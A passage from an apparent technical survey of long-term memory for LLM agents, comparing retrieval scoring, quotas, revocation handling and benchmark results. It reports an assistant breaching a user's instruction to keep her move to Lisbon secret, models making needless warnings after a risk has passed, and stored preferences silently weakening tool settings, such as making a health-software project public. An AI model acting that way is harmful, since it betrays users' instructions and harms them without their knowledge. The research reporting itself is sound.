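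In a small pilot, Ding and colleagues turned the five invariants into ten automatic checks and ran seven systems through nine sequences of events, such as a restart followed by a request that relied on an expired permission. Each system had 15 duties across the sequences. A reference system that applied the rules directly fulfilled all 15, three plain-text stores fulfilled 7 each, and two systems that extract facts fulfilled 4 and 3. A system with no memory fulfilled none, but it also leaked nothing.

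The pilot shows that software can satisfy the five invariants together, at least in simple cases. It is weaker evidence about existing memory systems, because the plain-text stores had no place to record things like a change of permission and were almost certain to fail at those duties. Ding and colleagues didn't add the missing labels to a fact-extracting system and test it again, which would settle the matter. They also found that only 27 of the 435 works in their survey included any way to reverse the effects of a bad memory.

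*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposes a related scheme called SSGM (Stability and Safety-Governed Memory). A write gate rejects new memories that contradict a set of protected facts, and a read gate filters what the search returns. An append-only log keeps the original observations, and the system periodically uses the log to correct its working memory. The paper proves that regular corrections limit how far stored content can drift from its source if each correction leaves only a bounded error. It contains no experiments and presents its main claims as hypotheses for others to test.

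The write gate wouldn't have helped in the Lisbon case. "Handover needed because of the move to Lisbon" is true and contradicts nothing, so the gate would accept it. In simplified notation, the read gate reduces the search results $R$ to a smaller set $R'$:

$$R' = \{m \in R : u \text{ may read } m \text{ and } w_m \ge \theta\}$$

The gate starts from the top-k results and keeps each item $m$ that the requesting user $u$ may read and whose freshness weight $w_m$ is at least $\theta$. It can only remove search results, so it can't recover an instruction that the search missed. The access rule doesn't help either, because the user herself is asking for the update and may read everything about her own move. The formula doesn't include the readers of the reply, who are the people who mustn't know.

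The freshness rule could make matters worse. The weight $w$ falls with the time since the system last used an item:

$$w(\Delta\tau) = e^{-(\Delta\tau/\eta)^{\kappa}}$$

With invented values of $\eta = 10$ days and $\kappa = 1$, an instruction unused for 19 days has a weight of about 0.15, so a threshold of 0.2 would remove it even if the search had found it. The append-only log would still hold the day-1 message word for word, but that satisfies only the storage invariant. The Lisbon assistant also satisfied that invariant when it revealed the move.

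## Ranking memories by importance, usefulness or future use

Pinning guarantees constraints a place in the context. Other remedies still make constraints compete with other memories, but rank them all by a salience score, which combines similarity with factors such as a memory's importance, age or past usefulness. The software doesn't have to recognise which memories are constraints, so a good enough score could even retrieve remarks like "My team doesn't know yet", which an extractor would probably miss.

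### Recency, importance and relevance

The method goes back to *Generative Agents* (2023), an experiment in which ChatGPT controlled 25 characters in a simulated town. The characters accumulated more memories than would fit in the context, so the software ranked them by a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{rec}}\cdot\text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{imp}}\cdot\text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{rel}}\cdot\text{relevance}$$

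Relevance is the memory's cosine similarity to the current situation. Recency falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the software last retrieved the memory. For importance, the model rates each new memory from 1 ("purely mundane") to 10 ("extremely poignant"). The software rescales all three scores to between 0 and 1 and gives each a weight of 1. Most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026).

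These are invented scores for the Lisbon case on day 20:

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-1 instruction | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.15 |
| Recent project note | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.20 |

The instruction has more than twice the note's importance and still loses clearly. A developer could raise the weight on importance, $w$, until the instruction wins:

$$0.25 + 0.9w > 1.8 + 0.4w \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w > 3.1$$

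But the same weight then applies to every other search. At $w = 3.2$, importance supplies up to 3.2 of the 5.2 possible points. Suppose the user asks for a client's phone number. A recent note with the number might score 0.9 for recency, 0.1 for importance and 1.0 for relevance, a total of 2.22. An old memory of her college acceptance, scoring 0.05, 1.0 and 0.1, would total 3.35. Five such memories would fill all five places, and the assistant wouldn't find the number.

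An importance of 0.9 is also high for the instruction. In *Generative Agents*, the model rates how poignant each memory is, and it gave a 2 to cleaning a room and an 8 to asking someone out on a date. A move abroad might get a high rating, but a rule about metric units or email drafts sounds mundane. If the Lisbon instruction had an importance of 0.5, $w$ would have to exceed 15.5, and at 0.4 no weight would be enough. A developer could instead have the model rate how much harm would follow if the assistant ignored the memory. That rating would be closer to what matters for a constraint, but the model would need to recognise the constraint, as an extractor does.

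The recency term also puts the instruction at a disadvantage, much as SSGM's freshness rule would. Each retrieval resets a note's recency, so notes retrieved in one search have a higher recency score in the next, while the score of an instruction that wasn't retrieved keeps falling.

### Scores learned from use

In *Generative Agents*, the model rates a memory once and never revises the rating. Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, propose updating it after every answer. Their default method estimates how much a retrieved memory $m_i$ contributed to an answer $a$ by calculating the share of the memory's distinct words that also appear in the answer. It then adds to the memory's importance $w_i$:

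$$\tau_i = \frac{|\text{words}(a) \cap \text{words}(m_i)|}{|\text{words}(m_i)|} \qquad\qquad w_i \leftarrow \min(1,\ w_i + 0.3\,\tau_i\,d_i)$$

The factor $d_i$ is $1/(\text{rank} + 1)$, so memories lower in the search results gain less importance. When no reference answer is available, the system can update importance only after answers the model was confident in. Importance never falls, because a memory that has been useless for ten sessions may be essential in the next.

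Anand and colleagues warn that this creates a feedback loop, since memories that the system already retrieves get more chances to earn credit. To counter it, they add a bonus for memories with few retrievals. After $t$ requests, a memory that the system has retrieved $n_i$ times gets

$$b_i = 0.05\sqrt{\frac{\log(1+t)}{1+n_i}}$$

The bonus is too small to get the Lisbon instruction retrieved. After 200 requests, it adds about 0.115 to the score of a memory that the system has never retrieved and 0.025 to that of one it has retrieved 20 times. Importance can't make up the difference either, because it only multiplies similarity, by roughly two at most. With the relevance values from the example above, the instruction would score 0.4 at full importance, while a note with zero importance would score 0.9. These scores leave out the remaining terms, the largest of which rewards shared keywords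 and would probably favour the note. The bonus alone would close that gap of 0.5 only after about $10^{43}$ requests.

A prohibition may also get little credit even when the system retrieves it, because the assistant can obey it without using any of its words. Suppose the assistant writes, "Ana takes over client calls for the team in June." This shares only the word "team" with the day-1 instruction, which has 12 distinct words. If the assistant breaks the instruction by adding "because of the move to Lisbon", the answer shares four words with it, so the instruction would get four times as much credit as when the assistant obeys it. This is an inference from the formula, since Anand and colleagues tested factual questions, where the answer usually contains words from a useful memory.

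They also tested a method that removes a memory and checks whether the answer changes. It would credit the instruction whenever the model would have mentioned Lisbon without it. This method takes about ten times as long (a median of 67 milliseconds instead of 6.7), and it can only credit the instruction if the system has retrieved it.

On LoCoMo, the gains from learned importance were small. Without it, the search placed 58.8% of the needed memories in the top five.

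| Added to the search | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Learned importance, no bonus | +0.42 |
| Learned importance and bonus, all answers | +1.13 |
| Learned importance and bonus, confident answers only | +1.50 |
| Learned importance and bonus, with reference answers | +1.84 |

The 0.42-point gain could be due to chance. The complete system beat plain cosine search by 11.92 points, so most of its advantage must come from its other parts, such as keyword matching.

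Kumar, Ba and Pan (2026), in *MemArchitect*, combine learned usefulness with forgetting. They describe retrieval as an auction in which memories compete for space in the context. Each memory's score is a product,

$$\text{score} = s \cdot R^{\lambda} \cdot (1 + \beta U) \qquad\qquad R = \left(1 + \frac{19}{9}\cdot\frac{t}{S}\right)^{-1}$$

where $s$ is similarity and $U$ is past usefulness. $R$ models how well a person would remember something after time $t$, and the stability $S$ grows with each successful retrieval. The system sets $\lambda$ to 0 for questions about facts, which makes age irrelevant, and to 1 for requests that need reasoning. A second model also discards any candidate that it considers unconnected to the request.

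With an invented stability of 10 days, the Lisbon instruction has an $R$ of about 0.20 on day 20. If the system classes the planning update as a reasoning task, the instruction's similarity falls from 0.41 to 0.08. But the system might delete the instruction before then. When the stored text becomes repetitive, a cleanup process deletes memories with an $R$ below 0.3, a level the instruction would reach on day 12. Dozens of similar handover notes are the kind of text that triggers this cleanup, so they could cause the system to delete the instruction. The system would then no longer satisfy even the storage invariant.

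The benchmark results show a similar loss. With the model Llama-3.1-8B, MemArchitect answered 27.1% of LoCoMo's questions about time correctly, compared with 72.0% for MemOS, a rival system that keeps everything. Kumar and colleagues attribute the drop to the deletion of facts that came up only once. Most standing constraints also come up only once. Llama-3.1-8B's average over the four question types fell from 56.8% to 44.2%. The average improvement of 7.45 points that they report combines this model with another, which they compared with a different rival. They don't test each policy separately. Anand and colleagues also found deletion risky, since pruning by usefulness destroyed needed evidence in 64% to 84% of the operations they audited.

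### Usefulness for the next decision

A memory can share words with an answer without having affected it. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemCredit*, instead measure whether an agent would do worse without the memory. For a memory $m$, a situation $s$ and a set $S$ of other memories in the context, its utility is

$$U(m; s, S) = E[Q \mid s,\ S \cup \{m\}] - E[Q \mid s,\ S]$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the agent's decision. To estimate this, they restored a saved state of a simulated household task from ALFWorld, ran the agent once with the memory and once without it, and compared the rewards.

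In 86.9% of 1,041 such comparisons, the memory made no measurable difference. The correlation between relevance and utility was −0.011 overall, but −0.191 in one part of the data and +0.135 in another. Relevance is therefore a poor predictor of which memories an agent needs, at least in this benchmark.

Running every task twice would be too slow in normal use, so a small statistical model learns to predict utility from these comparisons. MemCredit then works in three steps:

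1. A relevance search collects a pool of candidates.
2. The predictor estimates what each candidate would add to the memories already chosen.
3. The system adds the candidate with the highest predicted utility per token, and repeats this until no remaining candidate is both useful and short enough to fit.

The strongest competitor in the tests was a system from *MemArbiter* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which sorts memories into types such as goals, constraints and past attempts. The table gives results on ALFWorld, with 500 tokens of memory, and on WebShop.

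| Method | ALFWorld tasks completed, % | WebShop score |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 65.7 | 0.407 |
| Embedding search | 71.6 | 0.451 |
| MemArbiter | 82.8 | 0.586 |
| MemCredit | 86.6 | 0.612 |

An ablation (a test that removes or replaces parts of a system) suggests that predicted utility accounts for much of the gain. Ranking by utility alone completed 84.3% of the ALFWorld tasks, while an equal mixture of utility and relevance completed 78.4%. Dropping some of the predictor's inputs raised the final result to 86.6%. That is a gain of three tasks out of 134, and the team seems to have chosen the change based on results from the same 134 tasks.

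MemCredit's lead over MemArbiter is less certain with more memory. At 750 tokens, Guo, Zhang and colleagues report 90.3% for MemCredit and 85.8% for MemArbiter, but Dong and colleagues report 92.5% for MemArbiter with the same model and tasks. MemCredit's lead over keyword search is more certain, although keyword search did slightly better with GPT-5.4 as the agent.

Remembering some constraints does have high utility when utility is measured by task success. In WebShop, a user might want a shirt under a certain price, and an agent that forgets the limit buys the wrong shirt and loses reward. The Lisbon instruction is different because it makes the task slightly harder. An update that explains why the handover is happening is probably more informative than one that doesn't. If $Q$ measures only how good the update is, the instruction's utility is zero or negative, and an accurate predictor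 would leave it out.

A developer could fix this by including breaches in $Q$. Let $\Delta G$ be the instruction's effect on the quality of the update, $\Delta B$ its effect on the probability of a breach, and $\mu$ the cost of a breach:

$$U = \Delta G - \mu\,\Delta B$$

If the instruction lowers the quality of the update by 0.05 and reduces the probability of a breach from 0.60 to 0.05, then $U = -0.05 + 0.55\mu$. Even a small penalty would make $U$ positive, since $\mu$ only has to be above about 0.09.

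Breaches are hard to measure because someone has to know which constraints are active, and a developer who had that list could simply pin them all. The approach would be worthwhile only if a predictor trained on known constraints learned to recognise new ones, which nobody seems to have tested. Like a reranker, MemCredit can't recover a memory that the first search misses.

### Guessing future uses in advance

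T-Mem, by Weidong Guo and colleagues, is designed to prevent that early loss. When the system stores a memory, it also stores triggers, which are short model-written descriptions of later situations in which the memory might matter. (Elsewhere in this report, "trigger" means the later request itself.) A remark about a colleague's seafood allergy, for example, might get a trigger about choosing a restaurant for a team dinner. The search can then match a request to the trigger, even if the request has nothing in common with the original remark.

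T-Mem divides conversations into scenes and extracts separate facts from them. Each scene gets a description of what happened and a set of forward-looking "Horizon" triggers. Facts get triggers of both kinds as well. A request then goes through four steps:

1. The system finds the 15 topics that best match the request and collects their scenes.
2. It adds scenes whose triggers match, whatever their topic, and keeps the best five scenes.
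3. It collects the facts from those scenes, adds any fact with a trigger whose similarity to the request is at least 0.85, and keeps the best 15 facts.
4. It appends a short profile of the speaker, which doesn't take up any of these places.

To choose the best candidates, the system combines several rankings, such as one by keywords and one by embeddings. A candidate $d$ gets

$$\text{RRF}(d) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{1}{k_0 + \text{rank}_m(d)}$$

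where $M$ is the number of rankings and $k_0$ is a constant that reduces the advantage of first place. A trigger therefore gets a memory into the pool, but the memory still has to compete for one of the final places.

On LoCoMo-Plus, where questions are chosen not to resemble the remarks they depend on, T-Mem scored 74.81% and the next-best system, HyperMem, scored 48.63%. Such differences can reflect how much text each system retrieves. Sheverev and colleagues found that Graphiti, another memory system, came first on one of their benchmarks while returning up to 2.6 million characters per question, but came last once they limited every system to about 30,000. T-Mem used fewer tokens per question than HyperMem, so it did not have this advantage.

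The ablations support the idea of forward-looking triggers:

| Version of T-Mem | Factual questions (LoCoMo), % | Implied constraints (LoCoMo-Plus), % |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.3 | 74.8 |
| No triggers on facts | 78.8 | 74.6 |
| No scene descriptions | 79.9 | 70.1 |
| No Horizon triggers | 80.2 | 62.3 |
| Neither scene descriptions nor Horizon triggers | 79.9 | 52.6 |

Removing both kinds of scene trigger hardly affects factual recall but lowers the LoCoMo-Plus score by 22 points. A developer who tested only factual recall would conclude that the triggers were useless.

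There are reasons for caution, however. T-Mem and the LoCoMo-Plus benchmark both come from teams at Tencent, and three of T-Mem's authors also worked on the benchmark, so they knew what kind of link it tests. The 51.9% from the rerun in *Madeleine* is also close to the score that Weidong Guo and colleagues report without any scene triggers. This may be a coincidence, but it is worth checking whether the triggers worked properly in the rerun.

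Triggers seem well suited to the Lisbon instruction, because it names its audience. On day 1, a model could reasonably write the trigger "drafting a message or update for the team", which is close to the request on day 20. Triggers suit "Write every number as a word" much less well, because no short list of situations covers it. The handover notes would get triggers too, some of which would presumably mention planning updates. T-Mem would therefore make the Lisbon instruction easier to retrieve, but the notes would still compete with it.

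Writing the triggers also takes a fair amount of compute. Building the memory for one LoCoMo conversation took an average of 969 model calls and 1.56 million tokens, although T-Mem builds it only once.

### Deciding when to remind

*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system, developed at Meta, that waits until the main agent is about to act before deciding which memories to bring up. A second model, the memory agent, runs beside the main agent. At each step, it reads the task, the last eight messages and its own bank of notes. It updates the bank, which includes requirements, facts and failed attempts, and then either sends the main agent a short reminder or sends nothing.

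The memory agent reads its whole bank, so it can notice a requirement that doesn't resemble the current step. In one customer-service task, a customer asked to change a basic-economy ticket, and the memory agent reminded the agent handling the request that the airline's policy forbids this. In another, it pointed out that the records contradicted a customer's claim to have Gold status. Both reminders came shortly before the agent handling the request would have broken a rule, which is when the Lisbon user needed a reminder.

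With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 55.0% to 61.8% on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. When Opus 4.6 also did the tasks, its score rose by 2.4 points on Terminal-Bench and 2.5 on τ²-Bench. The Terminal-Bench gains correspond to seven more tasks out of 85 for Sonnet and two more for Opus.

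Wu and colleagues also changed parts of the system on τ²-Bench. The last column gives each of the three domains equal weight.

| What Sonnet 4.5 receives | Airline, % | Retail, % | Telecom, % | Average, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 68.0 | 49.1 | 55.3 | 57.5 |
| Reminders when needed | 78.0 | 57.0 | 57.9 | 64.3 |
| A reminder at every step | 72.0 | 58.8 | 59.6 | 63.5 |
| The whole bank at every step | 74.0 | 52.6 | 57.9 | 61.5 |
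| Reminders without a memory bank | 62.0 | 54.4 | 66.7 | 61.0 |
| Ten memories retrieved by Mem0 | 68.0 | 59.6 | 58.8 | 62.1 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that selective reminders work best. The evidence that withholding some reminders helps is weak, because the lead of selective reminders over constant ones comes from three airline tasks, and constant reminders did slightly better when every task counted equally (61.5% to 61.2%). The comparison with showing the whole memory bank is more relevant to pinning, because it suggests that a specific reminder can help more than a long list that is always visible. But the bank also holds facts and failed attempts, so the comparison doesn't show how well a short list of constraints would work.

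The memory agent can also make mistakes. It sometimes presented a guess as a fact, repeated what the other agent already knew, or raised concerns that led to unnecessary checks. It also needs to be a capable model. As the memory agent, Qwen3.5-27B made another agent slightly worse until the researchers trained it for the job. Because the memory agent decides at every step whether a constraint matters, a constraint may be stored in the bank and still not reach the other agent.

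### Reserved places

With all of these scores, constraints still compete with notes. A developer can avoid this with a quota that reserves $q$ of the $k$ places for constraints that the user wrote. In the Lisbon example with $k = 5$ and $q = 1$, the instruction would take the reserved place and the note on project deadlines would drop out. New handover notes could not displace the instruction, however many there were, because they would compete only for the other four places.

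If there are at most $q$ active constraints, all of them are in the context for every request, just as with pinning. If there are more, only the highest-ranked $q$ are included. The Lisbon instruction would probably still rank high, since it mentions the team and most rules about units or formatting don't. A rule about numbers wouldn't have that advantage. A quota may leave some constraints out because it fixes the length of the list, whereas pinning lets the list grow.

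Several existing designs include something similar:

- *FlexA-Mem* (2026) describes a system that subtracts the fixed instructions, the task and the most recent steps from the available space, and gives older memories what remains. This protects an instruction in the fixed part of the prompt, but not one that the user gives in conversation, unless the software moves it there.
- In *CALMem*, the software adds all facts from the current session to every turn, even when the context is so full that it stops adding memories of past conversations. Facts from earlier sessions need a separate search, so the day-1 instruction would have this protection only if day 20 were part of the same session.
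- *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) recommends a flexible share of the memory budget for each type of memory, so that a flood of short-lived events can't crowd out lasting facts. The shares shift towards whatever is most useful per token. If usefulness means task success, the share that holds the constraints might shrink.

MemArbiter comes close to a quota because it keeps constraints in a separate group and doesn't let them fade with age. It also checks whether a constraint's scope matches the current step, which is a closer measure of whether the constraint applies than similarity is. But it hides any constraint it rates as not relevant enough at that moment, so it doesn't guarantee constraints a place as a quota would.

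No published test of a quota for user-written constraints appears to exist. The nearest evidence is from *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), in which agents inherited a memory that stated an outdated constraint and could check only two archived records before acting. The agents made the right decision in 34 of 150 cases when they chose the records themselves, and in 145 when the same budget was directed to the critical record. Reserving part of a small budget can evidently make a large difference, but these agents could already see the constraint and used the budget to check whether it still held.

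The methods differ in what has to go right before the day-1 instruction reaches the context on day 20:

| Method | What it depends on | Effect on the instruction's chances |
|---|---|---|
| *Generative Agents* score | A high importance rating and a large weight on importance | Likelier |
| MEMOIR | Earlier retrievals in which the instruction earned credit | Slightly likelier |
| MemArchitect | Recent use, before the cleanup deletes it | Possibly less likely |
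| MemCredit | A place in the candidate pool and a measure of success that counts breaches | Likelier if both hold |
| T-Mem | A good guess on day 1 about later requests | Likelier |
| Proactive memory agent | A model noticing that the instruction applies | Likelier |
| MemArbiter | A match between the instruction's scope and the current step | Likelier |
| Reserved quota | A correct label and no more constraints than places | Guaranteed |
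| Pinning | A correct label | Guaranteed |

Both guarantees need a correct label, so if the software stored "My team doesn't know yet" as an ordinary fact, only the other methods could retrieve it. A developer could therefore pin explicit instructions and use T-Mem's triggers or a memory agent for remarks that only imply an instruction. A mistake by either would take up one place in the context or add one unnecessary reminder, which is a minor drawback if the method sometimes recovers a remark about a secret.

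## When a stored instruction should not apply

An unnecessary memory does little harm only if the model ignores it, and models often use it anyway. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, gives the example of a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's earlier interest in cosmetic surgery. The memory is accurate but doesn't belong in the answer.

Relevance filtering removes stored items that don't apply to the current request, and it becomes more useful as the memory grows. Suppose a user has given 50 lasting instructions, and two of them apply to the current request. If the model wrongly applies each of the other 48 1% of the time, independently, the chance of at least one mistake is $1 - 0.99^{48}$, or about 38%. Pinning keeps all 48 in the context for every request, while a perfect filter would prevent these mistakes by removing them. The user's circumstances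 also change, so a system that always recalls everything she once said will eventually apply a rule she no longer wants.

### Scope, expiry, revocation and conflict

A constraint's scope is the range of people, tasks and situations it covers. A constraint expires when it reaches a limit the user set in advance, such as a date, and the user revokes it by withdrawing it later. With $\mathcal{A}_q$ as the reasonable answers to a request and $\mathcal{A}_c$ as the answers consistent with a constraint, two constraints $c$ and $c'$ conflict when no reasonable answer satisfies both:

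$$\mathcal{A}_q \cap \mathcal{A}_c \cap \mathcal{A}_{c'} = \varnothing$$

*TRACE* (2026) describes a memory system that separately records each statement's scope, its period of validity and a link to its source. Knowing where a memory came from isn't enough to tell whether it still holds. For example, a genuine booking confirmation still links to its source after someone cancels the booking.

Small changes to the Lisbon case raise each of these questions.

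| Change to the case | What is in question | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for an update for the finance department | Scope | Leave the move out, or ask her |
| The instruction ended with "until 1 June", and it is now 3 June | Expiry | Mention the move if it helps |
| She writes, "I told the team yesterday" | Revocation | Mention the move if it helps |
| She asks for an invitation to her farewell drinks for the team | Conflict | Write a draft and check before sending |

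News that reaches the finance department will probably reach her team soon afterwards, so the purpose of the instruction extends to finance even though "my team" doesn't literally include it. The wording can also cover people the purpose doesn't. If one member of the team is helping her find a flat in Lisbon, she presumably doesn't want the assistant to hide the move from that person.

A stored instruction can expire without the assistant knowing. Suppose a user asks the assistant to keep something from her team "until I've told them myself." If she tells them over lunch, nothing in the memory store changes. Now suppose the instruction lasts until she says so, and she tells the assistant, "I told the team yesterday." She hasn't explicitly given permission, but most people would treat the remark as a revocation because there is no longer a secret to keep.

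Suppose a user has told a model not to mention that she is leaving, then asks it to write an invitation to her farewell drinks. The invitation would reveal that she is leaving, so her request implies that she has lifted the ban. But she may have forgotten the ban, or may plan to tell everyone before the invitation goes out.

Memory systems can mishandle even a clear revocation. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tests them with pairs of rules where the new rule forbids a harmful action that the revoked rule allowed. Graphiti records when the old rule stopped being valid but still returns it by default. Mem0 withholds a rule that carries an expiry marker, but its consolidation step added the new rule without retiring the old one. LangMem overwrote old rules inconsistently.

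Derived notes need separate checks, according to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026). On day 12, the Lisbon assistant might have written the note "Describe the handover to the team as a routine reorganisation." If this note outlasted the ban, the assistant could keep giving a false explanation to people who already know the real one.

### Warnings after the risk has passed

TriggerBench also includes 289 negative controls, in which the model should give no warning. In each one, the user has either removed the risk before the trigger, for example by restoring a security setting, or met the condition of a rule.

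| What answers the request | Warned when a warning was due, % | Stayed silent when the risk had passed, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole conversation | 42.6 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4.1, whole conversation | 55.0 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning, whole conversation | 77.2 | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, whole conversation | 94.9 | 43.9 |
| GPT-4.1, embedding retrieval | 48.4 | 62.6 |
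| GPT-4.1, Mem0 | 52.5 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4.1, A-MEM | 37.0 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4.1, Letta-Sim | 64.6 | 54.7 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that highly proactive models may have learned to remind the user every time. Reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause, because it raised GPT-5.2's score on the positive tasks by almost 18 points but barely changed its score on the negative controls.

A high score on the negative controls doesn't prove good judgement either, because a model that has lost track of a remark won't use it whether or not it still matters. When Zhang and colleagues lengthened the conversations to 40,000 tokens, one version of Qwen3-235B improved from 69.9% to 82.7% on the negative controls but fell from 52.2% to 28.3% on the positive tasks.

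Letta-Sim's results qualify the case for keeping constraints visible. Compared with the whole conversation, its permanent block of facts helped GPT-4.1 give more of the warnings that were due, but the model also gave many more false alarms. Letta-Sim still scored higher overall, 62.3% to 60.0%, because 77% of the benchmark's tasks call for a warning. If that share had been below about 70%, the whole conversation would have scored higher.

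The search-based systems also gave more false alarms, so permanent visibility can't be the only cause. More likely, the false alarms arise because all of these systems show the model only part of the conversation, which may include the risk but leave out the message that removed it. A pinned list has the same weakness if the software doesn't update it, as Zhu and Yuan found when they tested outdated lists. But GPT-5.2 had the whole conversation in its context when it gave its false alarms, so an up-to-date record wouldn't prevent all of them.

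### Preferences that leak into tool calls

A personal preference stored in memory can also change a setting in an unrelated tool call, a mistake that the user might never see, unlike a needless warning. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied such mistakes in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. In one scenario, the memory records that the user skims novels, and when the user asks for a large merge of product catalogues, the model chooses "quick" validation instead of "comprehensive".

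Their benchmark, MemDrift, has 105 professional tasks and five kinds of personal tendency, such as impatience or extreme thrift. The researchers ran each task without memories, with neutral memories, and with memories that expressed one tendency. They then counted the critical settings that changed for the worse compared with the run without memories. If $r_n$ is the share that changed with neutral memories and $r_b$ the share with biased ones, the drift is

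$$\Delta = r_b - r_n$$

Across eight models, $r_n$ was 0.05 to 0.12 and $r_b$ was 0.38 to 0.83, so $\Delta$ ranged from 0.33 to 0.78. These are worst-case figures, because a model rewrote each scenario over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible and could see the tool's settings when it wrote the memories. The benchmark therefore can't show how often the effect happens to ordinary users. When each task was given memories written for a different one, Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of its original drift and GPT-5.4 showed 41%, so the effect doesn't depend on matching words.

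Dabas and colleagues also scanned 6,062 real tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software. The scanner flagged 608 (10%) as having settings that a personal preference could affect. To check the scanner, the researchers copied the specifications of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools into their test system. They produced drift in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one case, a new GitLab project containing regulated health software became public instead of private.

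To find out what happens inside a model, they examined Llama-3.3-70B just before it chose a critical setting. They first told the model outright to show a tendency, and then told it to show the opposite. The difference between its average activations (the numbers it computes internally) in the two cases gives a direction $v$. They then measured how far the memories $M$ moved the activations $a$ along that direction, compared with no memories:

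$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{bias}} - \bar{a}_{\text{opposite}} \qquad\qquad \pi_M = \frac{(a_M - a_\varnothing)\cdot v}{|v|}$$

Biased memories moved the activations further along $v$ than neutral ones did for all five tendencies. The model seems to have partly treated a remark about novels as an instruction to work fast. Moving the activations back along $v$ restored the correct setting in 49 of the 66 calls that had drifted, which is good evidence that this direction affects the model's choice.

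Biased memories also drew attention away from the request and the tool's description, especially when they shared words with a setting. Replacing those words with synonyms reduced the drift from 0.331 to 0.237, so shared vocabulary explains only part of it. The analysis covers only one model, and others may work differently.

### How far instructions and filters help

Dabas and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to classify each memory by relevance and ignore the irrelevant ones. The share of settings that changed for the worse fell from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 for neutral memories.

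A separate filter did better on the benchmark. A small model, Qwen3-8B, screened the memories first and removed every biased one. This test was easy because the memories came from private life and the tasks from work. The researchers then built 50 harder cases, in which recognising a relevant memory took several steps of reasoning. For example, a memory that the user follows the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics is relevant to meal planning because it implies a vegetarian diet. In these cases, the filter kept only 61.0% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones. Such a filter might well remove the Lisbon instruction when the user asks for a planning update, which would bring back the original problem.

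Some memories are on topic but still shouldn't affect the answer. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) pairs situations in which the same request should lead to different answers. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. He can afford it in one situation, but in the other he has only enough credit for coffee from an urn. A relevance filter marked the stored preference as relevant to both situations in 98.6% of the 1,227 pairs, so filtering by topic can't reliably separate situations where a preference should apply from those where it shouldn't.

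When choosing from a list, seven of the eight models picked suitable replies for both situations in 54% to 66% of pairs, and Grok 4.6 did so in 24%. No model did so in more than 18.3% of pairs when it had to write its own answers. Claude Opus 5 chose the urn coffee from the list, but its own answer told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. The low scores may exaggerate the problem a little, because Lu and colleagues excluded answers that covered both possibilities, which some users would find helpful.

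A stricter prompt raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 17.9% to 26.8% when it wrote its own answers. In the multiple-choice version, the same prompt made most models less likely to use a preference wrongly, but it also made seven of the eight less likely to use a preference that did apply.

### Users who change their minds

Users also revise instructions within a single task. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "intent drift" for cases where requirements that the user has replaced or withdrawn still affect the result. Its benchmark, IntentFlux, turns tasks such as programming and database questions into conversations where the user adds, changes and withdraws requirements. The benchmark includes a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade.

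Eight models fully solved 58% to 64% of 125 tasks when the final request came in a single message, but 18% to 26% in the hardest conversations. Length alone doesn't explain the drop. In a separate comparison, the average score was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 for conversations with no changes, and 0.469 for conversations with changes and the same number of turns.

The proposed repair, StateForge, keeps a list of current requirements:

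1. After each user message, a tracking model updates the list.
2. It removes anything the user has withdrawn or replaced, along with conclusions that depended on it.
3. The software inserts the list just before the user's latest message.
4. A final check compares the answer with the required format and can ask for a new one.

If the Lisbon user revoked her ban, the tracker should also remove the idea of presenting the handover as a routine reorganisation. The table shows Qwen3.5-122B's average scores on medium-difficulty conversations, with the single-message score for comparison.

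| What the model receives | Mean score |
|---|---|
| The conversation with a rolling summary | 0.354 |
| The whole conversation | 0.367 |
| The conversation after compaction | 0.392 |
| The whole conversation with StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The whole conversation with a perfect list | 0.549 |
| The final request in a single message | 0.778 |

StateForge recovers about a quarter of the loss. Even a perfect list recovers only 44%, perhaps because the withdrawn requirements are still in the conversation above it. A simpler recap with the same number of model calls and tokens did about as well as StateForge, within the precision of the experiment. Reminding the model of what is current evidently helps, but the experiment doesn't show that the reminder has to be StateForge's kind of list.

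### Letting the user set the strength of memory

A user may want an assistant to rely less on the past without withdrawing any stored instructions. *Controllable Memory Usage* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, ACL, July 2026) describes a way for users to choose how strongly memory shapes an answer. A judge model rates each answer from 1, for one based mainly on general knowledge, to 5, for one that closely follows stored project material. The error is $|D - p|$, where $D$ is this rating and $p$ is the level the user wants.

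Ordinary prompts did little to change how much the models relied on memory. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Qwen models mostly produced answers at reliance levels 4 and 5, even when told to use memory only slightly. Huang and colleagues call this memory anchoring. Their method, SteeM, first trains a model on answers paired with requests for the level of reliance those answers show, then rewards it for matching the requested level and answering well.

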